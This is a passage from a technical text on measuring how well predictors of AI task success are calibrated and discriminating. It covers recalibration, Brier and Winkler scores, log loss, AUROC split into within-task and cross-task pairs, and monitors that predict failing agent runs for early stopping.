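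All three methods need the separate recalibration set described in the previous section. A predictor is usually more accurate on its own training data, so a correction fitted there would be too weak for new inputs. Testing on the recalibration data is also misleading. After isotonic regression on the ten inputs, each group's prediction equals its success rate, so an ECE computed on those groups is zero. But the method now predicts certain success for any input with an original prediction of 0.95, based on only two runs. Isotonic regression is the most prone to this problem because it is the most flexible, so Platt scaling is often safer when labels are scarce.

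A biased measure can also lead to the wrong choice of recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared isotonic regression, temperature scaling and a simple binning method on ten image classifiers. Choosing by ordinary ECE gave the same method as choosing by their best estimate of the true calibration error for only three classifiers, and choosing by the sweep did so for seven.

### Opposite errors in two subgroups

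Good calibration on average can hide large errors in both directions. Suppose a predictor gives 0.70 to all of these inputs:

| Group | Inputs | Prediction | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 100 | 0.70 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Long questions | 100 | 0.70 | 50 | 0.50 |
| All | 200 | 0.70 | 140 | 0.70 |

The ECE is zero with any binning, although the predictor is wrong by 0.20 in both groups. An operator with a threshold of 0.65 would accept every long question, and the system would get half of them wrong. Users who mostly ask long questions would find the predictor badly overconfident.

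Recalibrating all the predictions together can't fix this, because the 200 inputs have the same prediction and would all be given the same new one. The evaluator has to recalibrate each group separately or add question length to the predictor's inputs. Either way, each group needs enough labels of its own.

Lane describes work in which models tended to be underconfident on inputs with many similar examples and overconfident on those with few, and the errors partly cancelled in ECE. An evaluator should therefore check calibration separately by task, language, difficulty or any other property that may change in use. It is better to choose the groups in advance, because a search through many small groups will find some large gaps by chance.

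### How well calibrated predictions of AI success are

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, May 2026) compared how 12 language models handled standard and hard questions across 38 tasks in eight domains, including coding, mathematics, science and understanding people. Most of the standard tasks came from BIG-Bench, an older collection, and the hard ones included questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. After answering, each model rated its confidence, ability and effort from 1 to 10. The researchers converted the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale and reversed the effort scores, assuming that high effort signals likely failure.

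The signed gap is the estimated success minus the actual accuracy, so a positive number means overconfidence. The table shows six of the models and the simple average of all 12.

| Model | Confidence, standard | Confidence, hard | Effort, standard | Effort, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 mini | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
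| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.25 | 0.49 | −0.12 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Every model had a larger confidence gap on hard questions than on standard ones, and the gap roughly doubled on average. A correction learned on standard questions would therefore be too small for hard ones. If an operator subtracted GPT 5.2 mini's average gap on standard questions from all its confidence ratings, a gap of about 0.26 would remain on the hard questions.

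Effort ratings did better, but their average gap of zero on standard questions is partly due to positive and negative gaps cancelling out across models, since the gaps averaged about 0.08 in absolute value. Llama 3.3 70B is a real example of the subgroup problem, because its effort rating was too pessimistic on standard questions and too optimistic on hard ones. On a test set with about 36 percent standard questions, its average gap would have been zero.

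The ratings can't be judged as probabilities as precisely as these numbers suggest. The models rated themselves out of 10, and an 8 didn't necessarily mean an 80 percent chance of success, so part of each gap comes from the rescaling. Grading may also have widened the gaps on hard questions, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues required an exact match on open-ended problems from Humanity's Last Exam, and exact matching can mark a correct answer wrong. Neither problem obviously explains why the gap grew for all 12 models. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

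Confidence based on agreement between answers shows a similar pattern. Yu, Niu and colleagues (*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, 2026) sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and assigned high confidence when most agreed. For instance, two equally common meanings give a confidence of 0.5. Across four question-answering sets, the average ECE was 0.17 for a Llama model, 0.26 for a Qwen model and 0.20 for a Mistral model. The Llama model's ECE was 0.08 on TriviaQA, where it answered 67 percent of questions correctly, and 0.29 on HotpotQA, where it answered 19 percent correctly.

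Yu and colleagues then trained the models to agree with themselves when right and disagree when wrong. This lowered their average ECEs to 0.11, 0.11 and 0.13. The training questions came from HotpotQA, and the improvement was smaller on some other question sets. On MS MARCO, a set of web-search questions, training lowered the Mistral model's ECE only from 0.30 to 0.25.

Predictors trained on a system's graded results can be much better calibrated than a model's ratings of its own answers. Zhou and colleagues' demand-based assessor had an average ECE below 0.04, even on new benchmarks. This isn't a direct comparison, because the systems and questions differ, but the assessor had the clear advantage of learning from success labels. A model's self-ratings aren't tied to its actual success rate in this way until someone recalibrates them.

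### Whether every benchmark should report calibration

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argued in September 2026 that every benchmark result should come with a calibration score. They found no measure of calibration in public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although all nine had results on dozens of benchmarks. They describe this check as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include calibration and showed that training on human feedback had made it worse.

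Advocates of reporting calibration argue that accuracy doesn't tell a user whether to trust a particular answer, and that most benchmarks already have the correctness labels needed to measure calibration. They want leaderboards to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat a missing calibration measurement as a flaw in the method. They also argue that developers optimise what they measure, so calibration will keep getting worse in training as long as nobody reports it. They accept that, for long, open-ended answers, researchers first have to settle what counts as a correct answer and what the confidence in it should be.

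The main objection is that a constant prediction can be perfectly calibrated. Predicting 0.6 for each of the ten inputs gives an ECE of zero, compared with 0.17 for the original predictor with five bins, so a leaderboard sorted by ECE would rank the useless constant predictor first. A developer could also improve a model's rank by making it state its average accuracy after every answer.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that predicting the overall accuracy for every input drives ECE toward zero, and point out that the Brier score, which includes a calibration term, doesn't have this weakness. But the objection also applies to their main example. They compare two models that are both right 90 percent of the time, and prefer the one that has lower confidence in its wrong answers. A model with 90 percent confidence in every answer is also calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help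 identify errors. The preferred model is useful because of its discrimination.

They consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it depends only on the ranking of the probabilities, not their values. This criticism is fair when people read the stated confidence or software compares it across systems, but weaker when an operator only needs to reject one system's least reliable answers. A calibration column would be informative alongside a measure of discrimination, the base rate, the binning and an interval. On its own, it could reward predictors that don't help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

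## Using the Brier score and correcting it for the base rate

A predictor that outputs 0.6 for all ten inputs gets a perfect ECE, but it can't get a perfect Brier score, because the Brier score compares each prediction with the outcome of that particular input. For $n$ inputs with predictions $p_i$ and success labels $y_i$, it is

$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. On the ten inputs it is 0.1735. Input 3, a failure with a prediction of 0.85, has a squared error of 0.7225 and so contributes 0.072, more than 40 percent of the total. Some authors add the squared errors for both outcomes, success and failure, which doubles the score to 0.347 on the ten inputs. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines it this way. Published scores are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

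### Why the true probability gets the best expected score

Suppose an input has success probability $\pi$ and the predictor reports $p$. The run succeeds with probability $\pi$, for a squared error of $(1-p)^2$, and fails with probability $1-\pi$, for a squared error of $p^2$. The expected score is

$$\pi(1-p)^2+(1-\pi)p^2 = p^2-2\pi p+\pi = (p-\pi)^2+\pi(1-\pi).$$

The second term doesn't depend on the prediction, and the first is zero only when $p=\pi$. Any prediction other than the true probability therefore has a worse expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, and the idea at least as far back as Good in 1952.

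Some reasonable-looking scores, such as mean absolute error, aren't proper. If an input succeeds 80 percent of the time, a prediction of 0.8 has an expected absolute error of 0.32, while a prediction of 1 has one of 0.20. A developer who chose predictors by mean absolute error would therefore favor those whose probabilities are too close to 0 or 1.

The formula also shows that an error of a given size raises the expected score by the same amount in either direction, though most people would not judge the two errors equally. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) discusses an event with a 10 percent chance. If that event is a failure, the system succeeds 90 percent of the time. A predictor that reports certain success is off by 0.10 and has an expected score of 0.1000. One that reports 0.75 is off by 0.15 and has an expected score of 0.1125. The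 first predictor gets the better Brier score, although an operator who relied on it would never expect a failure.

### Log loss and confident mistakes

Log loss is the other common strictly proper score:

$$LL = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big].$$

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, averaged over inputs. It differs most from the Brier score when the predictor is confident and wrong.

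| Prediction for an input that fails | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

On the ten inputs, the predictor's log loss is 0.522, compared with 0.673 for a constant prediction of 0.6. If the predictor had given input 3 a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.85, its Brier score would have risen to 0.201, still better than the constant's 0.24, but its log loss would have risen to 1.023, far worse than the constant's.

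This difference matters when failures are rare and dangerous. Suppose a predictor gives 0.999 for inputs on which the system succeeds 99 percent of the time. This is the mistake that barely affected ECE. It adds 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, an increase of less than 1 percent, and 0.014 to the expected log loss, an increase of about 25 percent.

With log loss, a few inputs can decide the result. If an input given a predicted success probability of exactly 1 turns out to be a failure, the average becomes infinite, and isotonic regression often produces predictions of exactly 0 or 1. Evaluators usually avoid this by limiting predictions to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999, but the score then depends on the limits they chose. One grading error on a very confident prediction can also add as much to the total loss as dozens of ordinary mistakes. The Brier score's fixed maximum is useful in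 theoretical work too. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) used the Brier score to guarantee the quality of models that classify AI outputs as safe or unsafe, with a method that requires a loss between 0 and 1.

Both scores penalize a prediction of 0.9 for a failure exactly as much as a prediction of 0.1 for a success, even if the first leads to a harmful answer and the second only to an unnecessary review. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) shows that the expected Brier score in effect averages over all possible relative severities of these two mistakes with equal weight. An operator who knows how severe each mistake is therefore needs a measure that uses that information.

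### Splitting the score into calibration, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score combines several things that an evaluator may want to know separately. Suppose a predictor outputs only a few distinct values. Let $n_k$ be the number of inputs with prediction $p_k$, let $\bar y_k$ be their success rate, and let $q$ be the base rate of the whole test set. The algebra in the proof above also works within each group, with $\bar y_k$ in the place of $\pi$, so the group's mean squared error is

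$$(p_k-\bar y_k)^2+\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k).$$

The weighted average of $\bar y_k$ over the groups is $q$, and the weighted average of $\bar y_k^2$ is $q^2$ plus the variance of the group success rates. Averaging the expression above over all groups therefore gives

$$BS=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-q)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

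The calibration term is the average squared gap between predictions and success rates, so smaller is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates lie from the base rate, so larger is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so the predictor can't change it.

Suppose a predictor gives a 0.9 probability of success to 60 inputs, and the system succeeds on 48 of them. The predictor gives 0.2 to the other 40 inputs, and the system succeeds on 12. The base rate is 0.6.

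| Prediction | Inputs | Success rate | Squared gap to prediction | Squared gap to base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The Brier score is $0.01-0.06+0.24=0.19$. Recalibrating the two predictions to 0.8 and 0.3 would lower it only to 0.18. Lowering it further would require a predictor that better separates successes from failures.

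If the evaluator bins the predictions, the three terms depend on the choice of bins, as ECE does. They also don't add up exactly to the Brier score, because predictions vary within each bin. Another approach is to recalibrate the predictions by isotonic regression. The calibration term is then the amount by which recalibration lowers the Brier score, and the resolution is the amount by which the recalibrated score falls below $q(1-q)$. For the ten inputs, this decomposition explains why halving every prediction made the Brier score worse than that of a constant prediction.

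| Predictor | Brier score | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1735 | 0.0485 | 0.115 | 0.24 |
| Halved | 0.2759 | 0.1509 | 0.115 | 0.24 |
| Constant 0.6 | 0.2400 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The halved predictions have the same resolution as the originals, so their score is worse only because of the calibration term. With only ten inputs, both terms come out larger than their true values, so the numbers are only an illustration.

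In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-14B answer factual questions and then judge whether each answer was correct, using its probability for "True" as the prediction. On 1,784 answers to TriviaQA questions, the Brier score was 0.314. Platt scaling fitted on separate questions lowered it to 0.189. The ranking didn't change, and the AUROC stayed at 0.779, so the whole improvement came from better calibration. A separately trained scorer reached 0.154 after the same kind of recalibration, with an AUROC of 0.852, so it was also better at ranking the answers. Terven and colleagues warn that a lower Brier score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration. A reader also needs the AUROC or the Brier score's separate terms to know what improved.

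### What a constant prediction earns

A predictor that outputs the base rate $q$ for every input has calibration and resolution terms of zero and a Brier score of $q(1-q)$. This is the score of someone who knows the system's overall accuracy but nothing about individual inputs.

| System's accuracy | Brier score of the constant prediction |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 |
| 60% | 0.2400 |
| 80% | 0.1600 |
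| 90% | 0.0900 |
| 95% | 0.0475 |
| 99% | 0.0099 |

A predictor can get a Brier score as low as 0.05 without distinguishing between inputs. If a system is 95 percent accurate, predicting certain success for every input scores 0.05, which is worse than the 0.0475 from always predicting a 95 percent chance of success. For a system that is 60 percent accurate, a score of 0.20 would be evidence of a more useful predictor, because always predicting a 60 percent chance scores 0.24.

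Comparing Brier scores across datasets with different base rates can be misleading. In Hoessly's simulations, predictions that equalled each person's true probability of smoking had a median Brier score of 0.168, while predictions of osteoporosis that were 0.1 too high had a median of 0.064. The osteoporosis score was much lower only because osteoporosis was rarer, affecting 7 percent of people, while 26.3 percent smoked. Always predicting the base rate would have scored about 0.194 for smoking and 0.065 for osteoporosis, so the biased osteoporosis predictions were hardly better than a constant.

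By the same check, the recalibrated predictor was probably still worse than a constant prediction on NQ-Open, Terven and colleagues' second dataset, even though recalibration lowered its Brier score from 0.544 to 0.237. When they used the raw score to decide which answers to accept, only about 30 percent of the accepted answers were correct. If the success rate over all the answers was no higher than that, always predicting the overall success rate would have scored at most 0.21. Terven and colleagues had fitted the recalibration on TriviaQA, where the model was right more often.

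A score close to $q(1-q)$ doesn't prove that the predictor is bad. If every input has about the same success probability, no predictor can score much better than a constant prediction of $q$. In a small test, even predictions equal to the true probabilities can score worse than the constant by chance. This happened in 6 percent of Hoessly's simulations of 300 cases with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. The same result applies to success probabilities between 0.8 and 1, because the Brier score treats successes and failures alike. An evaluator should put a confidence interval on the difference from the constant's score, using the paired comparison described earlier.

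### The Brier skill score

The usual correction divides the predictor's score by the constant's:

$$BSS = 1-\frac{BS}{q(1-q)}.$$

A perfect predictor gets a skill score of 1, the constant prediction gets 0, and any predictor worse than the constant gets a negative score. On the ten inputs, the skill score is $1-0.1735/0.24=0.277$, so the predictor's squared error is about 28 percent lower than the constant prediction's. The 95-percent-accurate system with a Brier score of 0.05 has a skill score of −0.05.

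In terms of the decomposition, the skill score is resolution minus the calibration term, divided by uncertainty. For the 100-input example, that is $(0.06-0.01)/0.24=0.21$. A negative skill score means that the predictor's miscalibration outweighs its ability to separate inputs, and recalibration may be enough to make the score positive.

The skill score gives every system the same zero point, but it doesn't account for unavoidable error, which is larger for some systems than for others. Hoessly compared two simulated populations with a base rate of 50 percent. In one, the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in the other they were more concentrated around 0.5. Predictions with random errors of up to 0.2 had a median Brier score of 0.179 in the first population, while perfect predictions scored 0.200 in the second. Because the base rates are equal, the skill score also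 ranks the flawed predictions above the perfect ones.

### Winkler's score

Forbes (2012), in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*, points out that the Brier score implicitly rewards predictions relative to a uniform baseline, which for two outcomes means a probability of 0.5. For a system that is 95 percent accurate, the natural baseline is 0.95. In 1994 Winkler proposed a way to build the chosen baseline into the score itself. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, use his score to compare predictors for systems of different accuracy, with the system's observed accuracy as the baseline $c$. Their formula is equivalent to

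$$W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(c-y_i)^2-(p_i-y_i)^2}{\beta_i},\qquad
\beta_i=\begin{cases}c^2 & \text{if } p_i\le c\\ (1-c)^2 & \text{if } p_i>c.\end{cases}$$

The numerator is the predictor's improvement over the constant on one input. As with the skill score, a perfect predictor gets 1 and the constant gets 0.

If $c$ equals the base rate, the skill score uses the same improvements but divides all of them by $c(1-c)$. Winkler's score divides by one number for predictions above the baseline and by another for the rest. On the ten inputs, the improvements total 0.135 for the five predictions above 0.6 and 0.53 for the other five. The skill score divides both totals by 0.24, which gives 2.77, or 0.277 per input. Winkler's score divides the first total by 0.16 and the second by 0.36, which gives $0.844+1.472=2.316$, or about 0.232 per input. Winkler's score is lower here because most of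 the improvement came from low predictions, where its divisor is larger.

The two scores differ much more for an accurate system. With $c=0.95$, the divisors in Winkler's score are 0.9025 and 0.0025, while the divisor in the skill score is 0.0475. The table shows how much single inputs add to each total before averaging.

| Prediction and outcome | Skill score | Winkler's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, success | 0.05 | 0.96 |
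| 0.99, failure | −1.63 | −31.04 |
| 0.50, failure | 13.74 | 0.72 |
| 0.50, success | −5.21 | −0.27 |

The skill score depends mostly on whether the predictor gives low probabilities to the inputs that fail. Winkler's score depends much more than the skill score does on whether inputs with very high predictions succeed more often than average. If a predictor correctly reports an input's success probability $\pi$, the expected Winkler score is $(\pi-c)^2/c^2$ when $\pi$ is below the baseline $c$ and $(\pi-c)^2/(1-c)^2$ when it is above. With $c = 0.95$, an input with a success probability of 0.97 is 40 percent of the way from the baseline to 1, and an input at 0.57 is 40 percent of the way from the baseline to 0, so both have an expected score of 0.16.

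This makes Winkler's score interesting to an operator who wants to find a very safe subset of inputs, but it also makes the score unstable. In the table, one failure at a prediction of 0.99 cancels about 32 successes at the same prediction, so changing a single label can greatly change the result of a test with few failures. The skill score is less sensitive to a single label and easier to explain.

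### Where the baseline should come from

Both corrections usually take the base rate from the test labels. This is arguably unfair to the predictor, because the constant forecast it is compared with uses a rate that nobody knew in advance.

When the system's accuracy changes between datasets, the skill score can depend heavily on whether the reference prediction is the training or the test base rate. If the test base rate is $q$, a constant prediction of $c$ has a Brier score of $q(1-q)+(c-q)^2$. Suppose a system succeeded on 80 percent of the training inputs but only 60 percent of the test inputs. Always predicting 0.8 would score 0.28, and always predicting 0.6 would score 0.24. A predictor that scored 0.26 would therefore beat the best constant available in advance but have a negative skill score relative to the test base rate.

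The choice of baseline can also move the two corrected scores in opposite directions, so either score is hard to interpret without its baseline. If the baseline for the ten inputs is 0.7 instead of 0.6, the skill score rises from 0.277 to 0.306, because always predicting 0.7 gives a worse Brier score than always predicting 0.6. Winkler's score falls from 0.232 to 0.143, because the divisor for high predictions shrinks, which gives more weight to the failed input with a prediction of 0.85.

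Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose an evaluator computes the skill score on one input, using a fixed baseline of 0.9, and the input's true success probability is 0.5. The evaluator divides the predictor's squared error by 0.01 if the run succeeds and by 0.81 if it fails. An error on a success therefore lowers the score far more, and the predictor gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.99 instead of 0.5. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1973 result by Murphy that the benefit of such misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent predictions grows. The benefit can become significant again if an evaluator computes a separate skill score for each of many small tasks and averages them. The score is also undefined for a task where every run succeeded, because constantly predicting that task's base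 rate then gives a Brier score of zero.

Winkler's score avoids this problem if the baseline is fixed in advance. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) cites his proof that the score stays strictly proper for any constant baseline between 0 and 1. The proof doesn't cover a baseline computed from the test labels, as in PredictaBoard, but this should make little difference with thousands of inputs.

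An evaluator can answer both objections by estimating the baseline from the recalibration set or from earlier use of the system. For example, *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) compared rain forecasts from 2005 to 2009 with a baseline of rain frequencies from 2002 to 2004. A second comparison, with the test base rate, is still useful because it shows whether the predictor adds information about individual inputs beyond the overall accuracy.

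A predictor can also get a positive skill score against a single baseline by distinguishing between tasks, even if it doesn't distinguish between inputs within a task. Suppose a system succeeds on 90 percent of the inputs in one task and 30 percent in another, with equally many inputs in each. A predictor that outputs 0.9 throughout the first task and 0.3 throughout the second has a Brier score of 0.15, compared with 0.24 for a constant prediction of 0.6. Its skill score is 0.375 against that constant, but zero against a baseline that uses each task's own success rate, because it gives every input within a task the same prediction.

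## Measuring discrimination: AUROC over all tasks and within each task

Unlike the Brier score, AUROC measures only discrimination. An evaluator can compute it by counting pairs of one success and one failure. The six successes and four failures among the ten inputs make 24 such pairs.

| Failed input | Prediction | Successes with a higher prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 2 of 6 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 5 of 6 |
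| 9 | 0.30 | 6 of 6 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |

The predictor orders 19 of the 24 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the same information for every threshold. Its vertical axis is the share of successes that the operator accepts, and its horizontal axis is the share of failures that the operator accepts. At a threshold of 1 the operator accepts nothing, so the curve starts at the bottom left. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up by 1/6 at each success and right by 1/4 at each failure, until it reaches the top right. The area under it consists of four columns, one per failure. Each column is 1/4 wide and as high as the share of successes with a higher prediction, so the total is

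$$\frac14\left(\frac26+\frac56+\frac66+\frac66\right)=\frac{19}{24}.$$

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC ignores the probability scale, as the halved predictions showed.

AUROC also summarises performance across all thresholds, although an operator uses only one. Suppose predictor B ranks the same ten inputs so that the outcomes, from the highest prediction to the lowest, are four successes, a failure, a success, three failures and a success. B orders 19 pairs correctly, as the original predictor does, so both have an AUROC of 0.79. An operator who accepts the top four inputs gets no wrong answers with B and one with the original. An operator who accepts the top eight gets three wrong answers with B and two with the original.

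The base rate and the severity of errors don't affect AUROC either. If each of the four failures appeared three times in the test set, the AUROC would still be 0.79, but an operator who accepted every answer with a predicted chance of success of at least 0.80 would get three wrong answers out of six instead of one out of four. AUROC also gives a failure that harms a patient the same weight as one that wastes a minute.

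### Why AUROCs from different systems may not be comparable

Like the Brier score, AUROC can mislead when compared across systems without correction, because the AUROC that a predictor can reach depends on how much the inputs differ in difficulty. This is true even though a random score has an expected AUROC of 0.5 whatever the base rate.

In the next table, we assume a predictor that gives the exact success probability of every input without access to the output. The base rate is 50 percent in each row.

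| Success probabilities of the inputs | AUROC of this predictor |
|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Half 0.4, half 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.83 |
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 0.90 |

In the row with 0.4 and 0.6, a random success comes from the easier half 60 percent of the time, and a random failure comes from the harder half 60 percent of the time. The predictor therefore orders 36 percent of pairs correctly and 16 percent wrongly. The other 48 percent are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is $0.36+0.24=0.60$. This is the best possible AUROC for advance predictions on these inputs, while 0.75 would be mediocre on inputs that are mostly very easy or very hard. So one system can appear more predictable than another just because its test set has a wider range of difficulty.

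In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with evenly spread success probabilities and ten answers to each. A predictor that reported each question's success probability and ignored the answers had an AUROC of 0.83, a Brier score of 0.17 and an ECE near zero. It gave all ten answers to a question the same score, so it couldn't help anyone choose between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, even though its overall scores looked good.

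### Splitting AUROC into same-task and cross-task pairs

When a system attempts each task several times, an evaluator can separate these two abilities. Let $S_u$ and $F_u$ be the numbers of successful and failed runs of task $u$, and let $A_u$ be the AUROC computed from that task's runs alone. The task has $S_uF_u$ success-failure pairs. Within-task AUROC is the share of all such same-task pairs that the predictor orders correctly:

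$$A_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_u S_uF_uA_u}{\sum_u S_uF_u}.$$

Pooled AUROC also counts the cross-task pairs, which compare a success on one task with a failure on another. If $w$ is the share of all pairs that come from the same task, then

$$A_{\text{pooled}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}},\qquad
w=\frac{\sum_u S_uF_u}{\left(\sum_u S_u\right)\left(\sum_u F_u\right)}.$$

This follows from adding the correctly ordered pairs of both kinds and dividing by the total number of pairs.

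Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the split with two bug reports from Django, a web framework. The same agent attempted each one ten times, solving django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. Suppose a predictor, without observing any run, assigns a 0.9 probability of success to every run of the easier task and 0.1 to every run of the harder one.

| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Correct, with ties counting half |
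|---|---|---|---|
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 9 | 4.5 |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 9 | 4.5 |
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 81 | 81 |
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 1 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90, but the within-task AUROC is 0.50, because all 18 same-task pairs are ties. The predictor could help an operator choose between the two bugs, but not decide whether to stop a run.

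Same-task pairs make up as much as 18 percent of the total here only because there are just two tasks. If $T$ tasks all have the same number of successes and the same number of failures, $w$ is $1/T$, or 0.2 percent for 500 tasks. In practice $w$ is usually smaller, because the system always succeeds or always fails on many tasks, and those tasks contribute no same-task pairs.

### How much of pooled AUROC comes from task difficulty

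Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this share in public collections of repeated agent runs. The first, second and fourth rows below cover software tasks, and LiveClawBench covers ten domains. In rows with several models, a same-task pair must also come from the same model.

| Collection | Models | Runs | Tasks | Task-model combinations with both outcomes | Same-task share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
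| SWE-agent | 3 Llama-3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 22.0% | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 27.6% | 0.003% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 21.9% | 0.009% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 40.6% | 0.068% |

More than 99.93 percent of the pairs in every row compare different tasks or different models. Most of the predictable difference is between tasks. A predictor that used only each task's difficulty tier and domain had a pooled AUROC of 0.826 on LiveClawBench, compared with 0.568 for one that used only the model's identity.

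Pooled AUROC therefore barely changes when a predictor gets better at ranking same-task pairs. In the Laguna-XS.2 runs, a predictor that went from guessing to perfect on these pairs would gain only 0.0003 in pooled AUROC if its ranking across tasks stayed the same.

A useful baseline is a "difficulty oracle", which scores each run by the same model's success rate on its other runs of the task. On the SWE-agent data, this oracle had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 without using any information from the run itself. Published monitors, which do use information from the run, often have reported pooled AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94, so a value in that range alone is not evidence that a monitor can recognise a failing run.

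The oracle needs earlier runs of the same task, so it can't score a new task. A predictor that used only the bug report's text and the repository's name had a pooled AUROC of 0.598 on the SWE-agent data and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. Better task descriptions can give a higher AUROC, as the LiveClawBench result shows. Monitors that read the LiveClawBench runs had pooled AUROCs of only 0.732 to 0.752, so a leaderboard based on pooled AUROC would rank them below a predictor that had no access to the runs.

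### How well monitors recognise a failing run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained monitors on features such as message lengths, error messages and repeated actions. They kept all runs of a task together when splitting the data. These are the results on the SWE-agent runs:

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
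| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Difficulty oracle, nothing from the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |

Some runs end before the later checkpoints, so the improvement over time could have come from a change in which runs were included. But among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC also rose, from 0.509 at one turn to 0.598 at ten. On SWE-rebench, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from two to twenty turns, while the pooled AUROC was about 0.66 to 0.67.

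Existing monitors had the same problem. Before the agent acted, the released version of EarlyEval reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench, although its within-task AUROC was necessarily 0.50. After one step, its within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.52. Linear probes on the models' activations averaged a within-task AUROC of about 0.51. For Laguna-XS.2, the probe test ruled out a within-task AUROC above roughly 0.554, but not a weak signal such as 0.53.

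Monitors did better on weaker agents. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that greater capability makes failures harder to detect. Still, a monitor tested on a weak agent needs to be retested before it is used on a stronger one.

An evaluator also has to choose checkpoints that a monitor could use in practice. A monitor cannot use "after 25 percent of the run", because nobody knows the length of a run until it ends. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor called Automata. Its AUROC was 0.630 at a percentage-based checkpoint and 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of the run visible. Using the run's final length as the only predictor gave an AUROC of 0.614.

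### How good a monitor has to be before stopping runs pays

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how high within-task AUROC must be for early stopping to be worthwhile. They created artificial monitors of known quality and replayed recorded runs of 250 software tasks, letting each monitor stop a run after five turns. They compared the monitors with a policy that never stopped runs but used its tokens on the tasks with the most expected successes per token.

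Adding a monitor increased the number of solved tasks only when its within-task AUROC was at least about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. If a monitor's errors were concentrated on harder tasks, it needed an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00. Early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens.

The bar is this high partly because choosing tasks well greatly increases the number solved. In runs of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 500 tasks, the policy solved 162 tasks with 2 million tokens, compared with 53 when the agent attempted the tasks in turn. However, the policy used each task's average token count from the recorded runs, which an operator would not have for new tasks.

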